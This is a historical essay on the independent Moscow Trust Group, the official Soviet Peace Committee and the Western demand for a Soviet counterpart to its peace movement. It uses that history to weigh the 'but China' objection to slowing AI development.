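# Independent peace activism in the Soviet bloc and its missing counterpart in China's AI debate

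## Why campaigns for restraint are asked about the rival country

In the early 1980s, very large numbers of people in Western Europe and North America campaigned against nuclear weapons, and their critics kept asking who was saying this in Moscow. The Soviet Union had an official peace committee, which the ruling Communist Party directed and which kept to the government's line on arms. From June 1982 a few people also campaigned without permission as the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA (the Trust Group), and the police began to detain them within about a week. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question about Beijing. Both campaigns ask for restraint in a dangerous technology that a rival country is also building. Restraint here means a deliberate limit, slowdown or halt, whether by agreement or by one side alone.

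Peace campaigners heard the question in several forms. Critics of a 1981 march from Copenhagen to Paris told the marchers to go to Moscow instead, and a second march went there in July 1982, as Stead and Grunberg (1982) relate in *Moscow Independent Peace Group*, a pamphlet of the campaign European Nuclear Disarmament (END). In 1982 Edward Leigh, who ran a British lobby called the Coalition for Peace Through Security, wrote questions for reporters to ask touring European campaigners. His premise, in the Reagan Library's *The Other Side of the Peace Issue*, was that Moscow would no more tolerate peace movements than free trade unions. In August 1983 the British academic Gabriel Horn asked in a Soviet newspaper where the Soviet Union's Greenham Common was, referring to the English air base where women had set up a protest camp. Nahaylo (1983) reports the exchange in *Squashing the peaceniks*.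 Two months later President Mitterrand of France remarked that pacifism was in the West and the missiles were in the East.

These remarks rest on the adversary objection, which holds that restraint is unsafe because the rival state will not restrain itself. A counterpart to the Western campaigners would be anyone inside the rival state who publicly pressed its government for the same restraint. Critics took the lack of counterparts as evidence for the objection, but that inference is less obvious than it looked, because a government can keep to a limit that nobody campaigned for or break one that has wide public support.

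In the AI debate, the objection concerns how far ahead American companies are. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow down only by as much as those companies lead authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the policy institute GovAI, quotes him in the newsletter ChinaTalk and calls all such arguments "but China". Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

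### The missiles, the marches and the Soviet state

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to station 572 new American warheads in Western Europe, on 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. NATO (1979) justified the decision by citing the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that was mobile, carried several warheads and was more accurate than its predecessors. At the same time, the ministers offered to negotiate limits on such missiles for both sides, provided that each could verify them. Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, according to CVCE's *The Euromissile crisis*, and the first Pershing IIs went to West Germany in 1983.

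HISTORY.com's *One million people demonstrate in New York City against nuclear weapons* reports that over a million people rallied in Central Park on 12 June 1982. On 22 October 1983, more than a million people demonstrated across West Germany, half a million of them in Bonn, according to the newsreel in German History in Documents and Images' *1 Million People Demonstrate against NATO’s Dual-Track Decision*. Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* reports about 700,000 in four West German cities and more than 200,000 in London on the same day.

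Nobody could have organised such a day independently in Moscow. The 1977 constitution promised freedom of speech and assembly, but Article 39, in the text that Bucknell University publishes, prohibited using these rights to the detriment of society or the state. Article 6 made the Communist Party the nucleus of all state and public organisations. According to a Soviet handbook in the Marxists Internet Archive, the Party directed each organisation mainly through a Party group inside it. Every legal association therefore answered to the Party, whatever election rules its statutes contained, and nobody could lawfully found an independent one.

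### What independence means

An independent group chooses its own leaders, funding and message without state approval. A ruling communist party sets up and directs an official peace committee to speak for "the public" on peace. A group's claim to be independent is not enough to tell the two apart. When END protested to Moscow about the treatment of the Trust Group, Yuri Zhukov, the chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee, cabled back that his movement was fully independent and needed no government approval.

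A peace group can be independent of its government and still agree with it. Members of the Trust Group told Stead and Grunberg that they were not dissidents and that they agreed with Soviet policy on nuclear disarmament. They proposed pen-friend bureaus, joint space flights, school exchanges and televised debates between the two governments. They asked the authorities for recognition but did not get it. They were independent because they could have changed their position at any time without asking permission.

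Yevgeny Primakov, the deputy chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee, gave the official reasoning when Horn asked him about Greenham Common. He said Westerners had to protest because their governments were preparing for war, whereas the Soviet government expressed its people's true aspirations, so the peace movement shared its goals and had nothing to protest about. This reasoning is consistent, but it defeats the committee's purpose abroad, because foreigners learn nothing from the agreement of a movement that must always agree with its government.

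In November 1983 some Canadian peace delegates, guests of the official committee, visited the Trust Group twice. One of them, Spencer, reported the conversation in *Soviet activist threatened* (1984). Yuri Medvedkov, a geographer who had lost his post, and his colleagues told her that the Group stayed outside the committee less because its aims differed than because it believed the West would never consider the Soviet peace movement authentic without diversity and grass-roots autonomy. Medvedkov said, "Our aim is not to criticise the government, but to help it." END's pamphlet also argued from the Soviet state's own interest, remarking that a gesture of toleration would have improved the Soviet image in the West.

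### Four things a counterpart might do

People who asked for a Soviet Greenham Common seldom explained what they wanted it for. A counterpart might show that the rival country's public wants restraint, protect campaigners abroad from accusations of one-sidedness, put pressure on the rival government, or report breaches of an agreement. These tasks require different people, and not all of them require independence from the government.

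A peace movement must be independent to show what the public wants, but independence is not enough. Mikhail Ostrovsky, a dental technician who joined the Group at its start and emigrated that summer, said that nobody could take part in an official peace march without an invitation, and nobody who had an invitation could refuse it, so the size of the crowd reflected how efficient the organisers were. But the Group had only fifteen or so members and, by October 1982, some 900 signatures, which were not a representative sample of the country. The wider public also did not want quite what Western campaigners hoped. Ostrovsky thought that the memory of twenty million war dead made people both long for peace and support a large defence programme. A woman in Leningrad told the marchers that her country had nuclear weapons only to protect itself. In *The USSR and the Arms Race*, the dissident brothers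 Roy and Zhores Medvedev warned the historian E. P. Thompson, END's best-known writer, that even unofficial "peace forces" in the Soviet Union would not all accept his argument. The Group sensibly included among its first proposals a Soviet-American institute with authority to poll both publics independently.

Day to day, the campaigners cared more about protecting themselves from the charge of one-sidedness, because it was widespread in 1982. Barlow (1982), writing for the Heritage Foundation in Washington, warned that Soviet disarmament propaganda was effective when combined with the efforts of European peace groups. According to the United Nations record, President Reagan told the General Assembly on 17 June, thirteen days after the Trust Group announced itself, that the Soviet Union was manipulating the Western peace movement while "stifling a budding peace movement at home". Some on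 the left agreed with part of this. Anderson, in *Staying Alive Is Not Enough*, contrasted the quarter of a million people at the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) march in Hyde Park with the 2,000 who came to Trafalgar Square a week later on behalf of Poland, then under martial law.

Working with an official Soviet committee could only deepen the suspicion that Western peace campaigners sympathized with Moscow. They needed to be seen defending people the Soviet state disliked. END judged that the Trust Group episode might have damaged the movement if British and American groups had not supported the group immediately. A Soviet group had to be independent to serve this purpose, but it did not have to succeed. A jailed group served it about as well as a free one, perhaps better, which is uncomfortable for its foreign supporters.

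Public pressure on a government requires independence from it, since a committee with the same goals as the government has nothing to press it for. Ostrovsky believed there would be no way out of the nuclear danger unless Soviet citizens could demonstrate and put pressure on their leaders, as Americans did. His colleagues who stayed in Moscow were more careful. One of them told Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) that the Group made a point of not criticising the structure of the Soviet state. Someone who works by private persuasion does not need the same independence. A senior scientist who has the state's revocable permission to deal with foreigners may reach a minister precisely because the state trusts him. He is not a full counterpart to the independent activists, because he presses nobody in public, but he may get further. END allowed that Western visitors could influence debates behind the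 scenes even in the official committees. The Soviet authorities preferred to keep the subject among insiders. Crisis Magazine's *Independent Soviet Peace Movement* quotes experts who told a court that it was "even unwise" to involve the uninitiated in discussing modern weapons.

That leaves the reporting of breaches, which requires independence, though independence alone is nearly useless. Ostrovsky said that very little of the military budget was public knowledge and that one had to read between the lines. To report a hidden missile, a person must know about it and be free to speak, but the state tells only insiders, who are not free to speak. The Trust Group had no secrets to give away, yet one of its members, the young teacher Oleg Radzinsky, got a year in a labour camp followed by exile in Siberia, officially for anti-Soviet agitation. Anyone who had told foreigners about missile sites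 could have expected far worse.

### An example with invented numbers

How much should a Western observer have learned from the treatment of such a group? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps here. Call the rival state "willing" if it will honour restraint so long as the other side does. Suppose the observer starts with a 30% belief that the state is willing. After some event E, the belief becomes

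P(willing | E) = 0.3 × P(E | willing) ÷ [0.3 × P(E | willing) + 0.7 × P(E | unwilling)].

All the probabilities below are invented, and serve only to show how the reasoning runs.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the state is willing | Probability if it is unwilling | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official committee calls for peace | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% |
| The state tolerates an independent group | 0.40 | 0.10 | about 63% |
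| The state jails members of an independent group | 0.80 | 0.95 | about 27% |

In the case of toleration the sum is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on one side and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 on the other, and 0.12 ÷ 0.19 is about 0.63. (Toleration and jailing are not strict alternatives. A state may let a group go on meeting while it locks up one or two members, so the probabilities in a column need not add up to one.)

The committee's call gives no reason to change one's belief about whether the Soviet government would restrain itself. In October 1983 the committee's deputy chairman, E. Silin (1983), claimed in a *Letter* to CND that 800,000 people had attended a Moscow rally against NATO's missiles. The archive holding the letter calls that figure highly exaggerated, but even an accurate figure would hardly matter, because the government would have ordered the rally whether or not it was willing to restrain itself.

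Jailing the group lowers the belief that the government would keep an arms agreement by less than four points, because a government that fully meant to keep one would probably have jailed the group too. Critics and campaigners both tended to miss this. The Party's reasons had little to do with missiles. Posle's *Peace Movement in the Late USSR* recounts that Yuri Galanskov, a dissident who called for an independent disarmament movement in the 1960s, hoped it would break the Party's monopoly on peace associations. The Party could see that too. In 1984 Robert English, a Pentagon analyst, judged the peace movements of the Eastern bloc, taken together, "more ominous" for Moscow than Solidarity, the banned Polish trade union, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Likely power of Soviet peace movement noted*. The persecution of such a group shows that some people want restraint enough to lose their careers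 over it, and that the state does not let others find out how many agree. It reveals little about the government's intentions towards an arms treaty, so Reagan's remark at the United Nations, though a fair description of Soviet repression, was weak evidence about Soviet missiles.

Toleration is informative for the same reason, because the Party would have had to give something up. It would be weaker evidence if the state tolerated a group for show. If the chance that an unwilling state does this is 0.3 instead of 0.1, an observer who sees toleration should be only about 36% confident that the state is willing. END's point about the Soviet image is also a reason for doubt, because a state that expects to gain from a gesture has a reason to make it insincerely.

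### Treaties without counterparts

An arms negotiator might find all of this beside the point, because states sign treaties when it suits them and keep them when the other side can check, whatever independent activists in Moscow think. The record strongly supports this view. The Soviet Union had no lawful independent peace group when it agreed to the treaties Reagan listed in his speech: the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the ceilings on some weapons in the early 1970s. In the same speech, he complained of the arrests but repeated his offer to cancel the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles if Moscow gave up its SS-20s and two older types. He attached conditions about verification but none about the Trust Group.

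The Soviet Union did sign a treaty, on 8 December 1987, that eliminated both sides' intermediate-range missiles. It came out of talks that had opened in Geneva about six months before the Group was founded. *Solidarity in Search of Human Agency* (Gordeeva, 2021) dates the Group's activity from 1982 to 1989, so the Group was still active and still unofficial when the treaty was signed. The Soviet state was able to reach this agreement even though it had put peace activists in jail and in a psychiatric hospital during the talks.

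This refutes the claim that no deal is possible without a counterpart. It helps less when campaigners want their own side to stop first, because they then have to rely on the rival's willingness to stop, whereas a treaty can rely on inspection. It also doesn't answer the charge of one-sidedness, which campaigners have to withstand at home before any government negotiates. Qian argues that the "but China" worry is more about perceived threat than measured capabilities. If that is right, seeing Chinese people press for the same limits might shift American opinion in a way that another benchmark would not, though nobody has shown that it would.

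Verification and free speech were less separate than the negotiator's view suggests. Reagan told the General Assembly that only greater openness could create confidence in compliance, and he accused Moscow of breaking existing agreements on chemical and biological weapons and of hiding its true military spending. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, opposed one-sided Western concessions and still held that disarmament was inseparable from "overcoming the secretness of Soviet society". Inspectors and independent activists need some of the same permissions from the state, and in 1987 the Soviet government was ready to grant them to inspectors.

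## The official Soviet Peace Committee

The Soviet Committee for the Defence of Peace, usually called the Soviet Peace Committee, was founded in 1949 and was the only lawful partner in Moscow for Western campaigners. It belonged to the World Peace Council, an international body that began work in 1950 and gathered signatures and held congresses in support of Soviet positions. CND had long kept its distance from the Council because the Council was openly biased towards the Soviet Union.

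Stead and Grunberg describe the committee as small and rather grand. It had 450 members, who over the years included cosmonauts, polar explorers, actors, writers and the composer Shostakovich. Stead compared it to the Royal Society because membership was an honour that required little work. Prominent public figures led more than 100 local committees, which as far as she knew expressed only standard views. Yevgeny Fyodorov, a polar explorer and friend of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, led the committee until he died in the winter of 1981–82. His successor, Yuri Zhukov, was a political commentator on the Party newspaper Pravda and a deputy in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. According to Stead, Zhukov had to win a contest for the post and promoted the Scandinavian women's march of July 1982 as part of his programme.

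The committee's foreign critics and its own chairman both used much larger numbers. Nahaylo calls it "80-million strong" in 1983, which would be about three in ten of the 270 million Soviet citizens, children included. Zhukov told END that Soviet "peace champions" had held over 20,000 rallies in May and June 1982, attended by more than 60 million people, or about 3,000 at each. These figures are compatible with a committee of 450 only if they count everyone who came to a rally, signed an appeal or paid a contribution.

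### Permission and money

The committee needed the Party's permission for ordinary things. The exiled dissident Vladimir Bukovsky collected classified papers of the Party's Central Committee, and the Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda* lists dozens of decisions by its Secretariat, which ran the Party from day to day. In November 1979 the Secretariat dealt with transport for 400 foreign delegates on the committee's behalf. In April 1980 it considered the committee's request to renovate its building for 700,000 roubles, and that July it ruled on sending a delegation to a disarmament conference in Japan. Zhukov assured END that an All-Union Peace Conference had elected his committee, which had never sought any kind of official registration, but the Secretariat had settled the logistics and organisation of an All-Union Peace Conference on 20 November 1979.

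Bukovsky had spent years in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals, and he chose his documents to make a case. But they are the Party's own administrative papers, and it is unlikely that anyone invented a request to repair a building. The documents do not prove that the Secretariat dictated each statement the committee made. The Secretariat probably seldom had to, because the committee's leaders depended on it for their travel.

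The Central Committee's International Department, headed by Boris Ponomarev, set policy towards foreign movements. The Bukovsky Archive's *Pages of Shame* quotes the department's advice to increase the World Peace Council's funding after the campaign against the neutron bomb. The bomb was an American weapon for use against Soviet tanks, and President Carter reconsidered it after protests in 1977 and 1978. Bukovsky says that money for such work passed mainly through the Soviet Peace Fund, to which every Soviet citizen had to give part of his wages. Using published Soviet sources, he estimated that the Fund collected 400 million roubles a year, about one and a half roubles per person, though he called this figure very approximate. He thought that about a third of the money, or $35 million at the unofficial exchange rate, went to the West to pay for congresses, festivals and exhibitions and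 to fund organisations and individuals. The estimate could be far off, and Soviet citizens could not check it. Members of the Trust Group told Grunberg that the Soviet press did not report what the Fund did.

### How a position travelled

Surviving documents describe a disarmament campaign that the Party ran in 1976. The World Peace Council had issued an appeal the previous summer, on the 25th anniversary of its Stockholm Appeal against nuclear weapons. On 21 May 1976 the Central Committee decreed that Soviet citizens aged sixteen and over would sign the new appeal "on a strictly voluntary basis". It ordered meetings, exhibitions, festivals, posters and postage stamps to accompany the petition. The state news agencies and broadcasters were to report on the campaign regularly and, in material for foreigners, stress how many people were taking part. In July the Party confidentially told its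 allies that mass participation in the socialist countries would give the public elsewhere "an additional stimulus". Because the appeal formally belonged to the Council, the Soviet government could also appear to be answering an international demand, though it helped to fund the Council.

The campaign against NATO's missiles followed a similar course. On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced a moratorium on deploying SS-20s and promised retaliation if the Pershing IIs arrived. Ten days later Ponomarev addressed a full meeting of the Peace Committee, according to a State Department chronology in Reagan Library's *USSR General [1981-1983] (4)*. The mass rallies of May and June followed. On 1 October 1983 the committee held a large rally in Moscow, whose participants declared the government "duty bound" to take countermeasures if NATO went ahead. The same day, Zhukov (1983), in *Letter, Yuri Zhukov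 to Members of the CND*, invited the British campaigners to cooperate against the missiles and likened the rally to their own demonstrations. The committee also sent pictures, including its *Photo of Rally in Moscow against the Deployment of Cruise and Pershing* (1983).

On 25 November, with deployment under way, the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced countermeasures. Eleven days later Zhukov (1983), in *Letter, Yuri Zhukov, President of the Soviet Peace Committee, to Bruce Kent*, told CND's general secretary that the countermeasures had "unanimous support" from the Soviet people, citing meetings all over the country and letters to his committee. So the committee had gathered a crowd to ask for measures the government had already threatened, then told foreigners that the public approved of them.

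Zhukov argued that the Soviet side had made one offer after another in Geneva, had put no new SS-20s in the European part of the country since March 1982, and had scrapped its older SS-5s. Andropov had offered to eliminate the more than 200 SS-4s, and a fair agreement would have left fewer missiles in the western Soviet Union than in 1976, before the first SS-20. The new American missiles could hit vital Soviet centres within six to eight minutes. Zhukov also quoted the rally's statement that it made no difference whether a missile aimed at the Soviet Union was American, British or French. A Soviet citizen could sincerely believe all this, and some people in the West agreed with parts of it.

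He never opposed a Soviet weapon in these letters. He praised only Soviet reductions that his government had already announced, and he described every Soviet countermeasure as forced. He blamed the United States alone for the breakdown of the talks. He was willing to endorse a slogan against nuclear weapons in both East and West, as the committee had done for the 1982 march. But the committee's own demands for the coming campaign, which he listed at the end of a letter about American missiles, required nothing of Moscow. They were that deployment should stop and that the missiles already deployed should go back, so that negotiations could resume.

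### Zhukov's quarrel with the nonaligned campaigners

Late in 1982 Zhukov had written to the heads of the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation in London, which had helped to launch END, and to other antinuclear groups. *West European and Soviet peace movements wage war of words*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in March 1983, summarizes what he wrote. He accused the Western campaigners of fuelling the Cold War by opposing Soviet as well as NATO weapons, and complained that they preferred to work with unofficial groups in Eastern Europe. He was annoyed that they would not let his committee help plan a large meeting in West Berlin in May 1983. He also claimed that NATO would install three or four times the 572 missiles it had announced and that the United States would put some in Israel, neither of which happened.

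Zhukov mainly attacked the idea of "equal responsibility" for the arms race. END's founding appeal in 1980 had blamed both alliances, and he wrote that it ignored the facts. People could reasonably dispute how to divide the blame. A Soviet journalists' leader told the 1982 marchers that his country faced 2,000 hostile bases while the United States had no Soviet ones around it. But Zhukov could not concede even a small Soviet share, because if Moscow was partly to blame, Soviet citizens had reason to protest against their own government, and the committee was failing to do so.

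Ken Coates, the Russell Foundation's director, replied on 1 February 1983 that the letter did Zhukov's committee a disservice with its "crude attempts" to present Western campaigners as agents provocateurs under the influence of the Western powers. He added that only a truly nonaligned movement could win enough public support in the West to stop the NATO missiles, as Zhukov wanted, and that "the price of a nonaligned movement is that it be nonaligned". Claude Bourdet, who led a French disarmament movement, answered the complaint about Berlin by saying that Western groups had no part in organising communist-backed meetings, so the Soviet committee would have to be content to attend Western ones as a participant or an observer.

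### The answer to the independents

The committee dealt with the Trust Group more crudely. When END and American disarmament groups protested against the arrests in 1982, Zhukov sent them long and largely identical cables. He told END that false reports in the Western media had misled it, and that nobody who represented the peace movement in the Soviet Union had ever been arrested. In the same cable he said that two of the Group had been sentenced to fifteen days for hooliganism after beating a woman on a bus. He said he knew none of these people, although they had sent their proposals to his committee in June and received no reply. He added that they had never taken part in the committee's rallies, which he seemed to treat as proof that they did not work for peace.

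Other committee officials told the Scandinavian marchers different stories, including one in which a professor had hit a bus conductor. END's pamphlet gives another version, in which a woman pushed one of the two men, the physicist Yuri Khronopulo, on a station platform and then shouted at him to take his hands off her. Grigory Lokshin, the committee's secretary, told the marchers that the Group were drunks and provocateurs working for the CIA. In November the state news agency TASS called them "anti-Soviet renegades, criminals and imposters" and said Western intelligence was manipulating them. The historian Irina Gordeeva, writing in Posle, counts the committee among the leading participants in this campaign to discredit the Group.

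In 1983, court experts stated the official view more frankly at the trial in Siberia of two men who had collected signatures for the Group. Sergei Batovrin, the Group's first spokesman, quotes their opinion in Crisis Magazine. The experts held that any appeal to the Soviet people over the heads of Party and government "discredits the Government". They also accused the Group of damaging the state's authority among foreign forces that "really can be used as an effective reserve" in the struggle against imperialism, a phrase Batovrin took to mean the Western peace movement. Batovrin was hardly neutral, but the opinion he quotes is consistent with Zhukov's public letters. The committee valued the Western campaigners as opponents of NATO, and an independent Soviet group gave those campaigners a reason to criticise Moscow.

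### What the committee offered

The committee could still help Western visitors. It gave the 1982 marchers a special train for the long stretches of their 3,000-mile route and sent five of its leading members to accompany them from Stockholm. Without its consent, the roughly 300 Scandinavians could not have walked through Leningrad and Moscow under banners against nuclear weapons in East and West. Grunberg thought this was the first chance Soviet people had to see an independent peace march in their own country. But the committee refused to let the march end in Moscow, saying this would look like a threat to the government. It also broke its promises. It had agreed with the marchers that their march would stay separate from a Soviet-run one from Moscow to Vienna, but Soviet Weekly then told its readers that the women were going on to Vienna.

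British delegations that travelled as the committee's guests reported that some of its officials would listen to criticism of Soviet military policy. END objected to the World Peace Council and had reservations about the committee, but it still favoured talking to the committee, provided that Afghanistan, Poland and the SS-20s stayed on the agenda. In its June 1982 letter to Brezhnev, END acknowledged that the Soviet press had covered its earlier initiatives favourably.

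Soviet coverage of Western peace marches sometimes revealed more than its editors intended. Television showed only brief images, but Mikhail Ostrovsky of the Trust Group remembered being amazed that the demonstrators' signs were handmade, which signs at Soviet marches never were. Gordeeva writes that from 1987, official peace organisations that wanted to adapt to the leadership's "new thinking" borrowed ideas directly from the Trust Group and the international movement. By then the Party was looking for such ideas, so this is poor evidence that the committee had pressed them on a reluctant leadership. Private conversations before 1987 may have had some influence, as END hoped, but it is harder to trace.

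People in the crowds probably had mixed feelings, and the same person could be both compelled to attend and sincere about peace. Gordeeva says that the official struggle for peace alienated ordinary people and that everyone remembered it as "dreary and dull" hypocrisy. Yet on the 1982 march, older women in the street wept when they saw the peace banners, which reminded them of relatives killed in the war. An architect in Leningrad told a Norwegian student that his family gladly joined peace demonstrations, but that people cared far more about food and an easier life than about getting rid of the SS-20s.

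The authorities worried that the public was absorbing the message. In November 1981 an unsigned article in Pravda demanded that internal propaganda be "decisively rid of sudden outbursts of pacifism". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, complained that some people took the struggle for peace to mean that "any peace is good and any war is bad". State Department analysts, in a report in the Reagan Library folder, attributed the mood to young people's alienation from the regime, their dislike of conscription and the prospect of service in Afghanistan. Official peace talk may also have contributed. Marshal Ivan Konev had already said in 1967 that Soviet propaganda encouraged false pacifist moods when it failed to link peace with military strength.

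### The charge of Soviet sponsorship

Others besides Reagan accused Moscow of manipulating the Western peace movement. The American policy paper *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982) attributes the shift in European opinion against the missiles "in great part" to a Soviet propaganda campaign. In December 1981 a French junior defence minister pressed the Assembly of the Western European Union, a defence organisation of seven states, to examine pacifist movements and the spread of neutralism. The Assembly asked its defence committee for a report by June 1982 and postponed another from its General Affairs Committee, written by Lagorce (1982), until December. Lagorce recommended, among other things, that members coordinate their defence policies and disarmament positions more closely, and so treated the marches at least partly as a problem of allied policy.

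The American government's confidential assessment was more specific than its speeches. On 15 November 1982 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that Moscow had given the Greek communist party some $1.5 million the year before for peace marches, anti-American propaganda and related activities. Moscow had also offered money and guidance to the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese parties. The World Peace Council's programme for 1983 included many Soviet suggestions, but the analysts thought Moscow might rely more on a lesser-known committee in Brussels to attract non-communists, because the Council's Soviet connection was "too blatant for many Europeans". The payments they described went to communist parties and front organisations, which falls well short of controlling the movement behind the mass demonstrations in Bonn and Hyde Park.

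Bukovsky went further, writing in 1982 that most of the marchers were well-intentioned but that "a handful of scoundrels instructed directly from Moscow" manipulated them. He later admitted that he had no direct proof at the time. He could, however, point to a Danish activist, Arne Petersen, who had taken Soviet money to publish his movement's petitions in the press, and to the West German Greens, who had publicly accused their communist allies of manipulating antinuclear rallies. The Central Committee papers he later obtained prove that Moscow planned, paid for and took credit for campaigns, but they do not show that it produced the crowds. Bukovsky was struck by how quickly the crowds grew, from 10,000 or 20,000 around the turn of 1980 to 350,000 in Bonn in the autumn of 1981, but NATO had announced its missiles in December 1979, and that was reason enough for people living near the proposed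 bases to start marching.

The charge of serving Moscow still hurt the campaigners, because hostile politicians could cite each letter inviting CND into "our common struggle", and CND could not stop Zhukov from writing. Supporting the independents did not fully clear the campaigners either, since some Western officials claimed that they were cultivating unofficial allies in the East in order to look independent. Zhukov, meanwhile, complained that the same contacts served the Cold War.

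## The Moscow Trust Group, 1982 to 1989

The Trust Group grew out of a private seminar that some Moscow intellectuals started in the spring of 1980 to apply the methods of natural science to subjects that lacked them, among them mass psychology, parapsychology and the causes of war. They asked experts to score the hostile phrases in newspaper articles and politicians' speeches, and plotted the results as an index of tension. They came to think that governments unable to revive their economies were turning to long military programmes and citing foreign threats to justify them. In 1982 members of the seminar, joined by some worried outsiders, judged the official peace committee ineffective and decided to act without it.

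Most of this history comes from the Group's own papers. *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984) contains English versions of the Group's appeals, prison reports and letters. It was published by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, an American government body that monitored human rights in the Soviet bloc and had a political interest in publishing the papers. The papers sometimes contradict one another on dates and numbers, but they also contain admissions that embarrassed the Group, which is a reason to take them seriously.

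### The appeal of 4 June 1982

On 4 June 1982 the Group's founders met foreign correspondents in the Moscow flat of Sergei Batovrin, a 25-year-old nonconformist artist. The Group later counted eleven founders, though the printed appeal carries ten names. By 8 July sixteen people were ready to sign a letter to American Quakers and give their own addresses and professions. They were four physicists, three mathematicians, two geographers, two physicians, two engineers, two teachers and Batovrin, and half of them held research degrees. Mark Reitman, one of the mathematicians, said that the Group had no leader and no charter, and that foreigners took Batovrin for the leader because he spoke flawless English.

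The founders addressed their appeal to the governments and peoples of both countries. They argued that a balance of terror could not reliably keep the peace, and that politicians, however sincere, were too bound by their interests to agree on serious disarmament soon. They accused neither side of aggressive designs. They wanted four-party talks in which ordinary Soviet and American citizens would take part on an equal footing with the two governments. Anyone could send a proposal for limiting weapons or building trust to both governments and to independent peace groups at the same time. Joint groups of citizens would choose and publicise the most realistic ideas, while independent scientists would analyse them and develop a single mathematical method for comparing the two arsenals.

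They also asked both governments to publish a joint bulletin and guarantee its distribution in both countries. It would carry the documents of the disarmament negotiations, proposals from each side, information on the effects of nuclear weapons, and uncensored material from independent groups. This would have obliged the Soviet state to distribute at home whatever a group of private citizens chose to write about arms. On the same day the founders proposed a United Nations committee with its own technical means of inspection and the power to ban certain types of weapon, which would have required far more of both governments than any treaty then in force.

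Most of the proposals from Soviet citizens were more modest. By the end of June the Group had compiled 27, including a Soviet-American marriage bureau, a ban on using dogs and dolphins to carry explosives, and lower postal and telephone charges. An average worker had to work seven hours to pay for one minute of an international call. The first proposal was for Soviet and American families, including those of government leaders, to exchange children during the school holidays, as a guarantee against surprise attack and a source of friendship. Reitman wrote that even a maniac would be unlikely to launch a missile at his own eight-year-old son. He conceded that other ideas, such as naming Soviet streets after Americans, were trivial, but thought that trivial measures were easier to carry out and might add up.

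### Reitman's optimum

Reitman also tried to calculate how many nuclear weapons the world should have. In the simpler of his models, the probability of war is the sum of two parts. The risk of an accidental war rises in proportion to the level of armaments, N, while the risk that somebody starts a war deliberately falls as N rises, because the attacker has more to fear. With a and b as constants for the two risks, this can be written as

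P = aN + b/N.

The total risk is smallest where the two risks are equal, at N = √(b/a). Halving the constant for deliberate war, for example by replacing fear with trust, would lower the optimal level of armaments by about 30%. Reitman concluded that existing arsenals were far above the optimum, but he admitted to a friend that he lacked the data to finish the calculation. His conclusion therefore rested on his judgement that the risk of accident was large compared with the benefit of deterrence.

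In Reitman's model, the recommended number of weapons is never zero. He thought complete nuclear disarmament was utopian, and that the Soviet Union had no right to disarm completely with a populous and well-armed China next door. An independent Soviet peace activist was thus making a version of the adversary objection, with China as the adversary.

Others in the Group were reluctant to discuss particular weapons. In October 1982 they wrote that a housewife could tell professionals nothing useful about weapon systems, though she could do a great deal for trust by writing to foreigners and meeting them. But in January 1983 Batovrin opposed any new intercontinental missiles in East or West and called for dissolving both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In May nine members proposed a two-year freeze on both superpowers' nuclear stockpiles in Europe, during which the governments would carry out a large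 programme of exchanges. The official committee's leaders never asked Moscow for anything comparable.

### Why they refused to be dissidents

The members had legal reasons for denying that they opposed the state. Article 69 of the constitution obliged citizens to promote friendship with other peoples, and the members took this as permission for their work. When a KGB investigator cited a 1932 provision on the creation of organisations, Reitman replied that it forbade only groups defending political or economic rights, and that the Group defended neither. He believed that calling for a weaker Soviet military could count as treason, which carried the death penalty, so the Group had chosen what he called "a most innocent goal".

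They were probably sincere as well, at least at first. In October 1982 they still suspected that local officials were behind the harassment, perhaps to help hard-liners into power, and in November they told the Supreme Soviet that the harassment damaged the country's prestige. They kept asking for recognition because a licence would have protected them, and because they believed the state ought to want their help. On the day of the press conference they asked the Moscow city council to register them as a citizens' group. In their November letter they asked the Supreme Soviet to investigate the repression and, if it thought their work harmful, to explain why in writing. In August 1983 ten members with academic degrees offered to take part in meetings that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, head of an approved committee of scientists, was holding with Western peace groups. He did not answer, and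 the Academy of Sciences ordered three of the group's members who worked there to leave Moscow on business trips.

The Group's members never attacked the Soviet system, but the authorities saw that their loyalty had a limit. In a November 1982 proposal to diplomats at the Madrid conference on European security, the Group called for a freeze on weapons, balanced disarmament, and the removal of "all barriers to free association between citizens of opposing nations". Accepting this would have required the Soviet government to open its borders, post and press, and so to change the system itself.

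### Arrests, hospitals and camps

Police first came looking for members on 8 June 1982. On 11 June three men broke into the flat of Vladimir Fleishgakker, a chemical engineer, and took him to a prosecutor, who warned him that the Group's activity was provocative. Police and men in plain clothes then blockaded several homes. They kept Batovrin at home for 28 days, Fleishgakker for 22 and the mathematician Sergei Rozenoer for two weeks. By 4 July the Group had counted 90 days of house arrest in all, 35 intimidating interviews with eleven members, and four disconnected telephones.

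On 16 July Yuri Medvedkov and Yuri Khronopulo began fifteen days in jail for supposed hooliganism, which kept them away from the Scandinavian peace marchers. On 5 August KGB officers raided Medvedkov's flat, where the Group was about to open an exhibition in memory of Hiroshima, and seized 88 of Batovrin's paintings. The next day the police took Batovrin to his draft board, despite his medical exemption, and then to a psychiatric hospital, where the staff gave him depressant drugs. A senior doctor told him that only the Soviet government could campaign for peace and that his activity was a symptom of illness. The hospital released him after a month.

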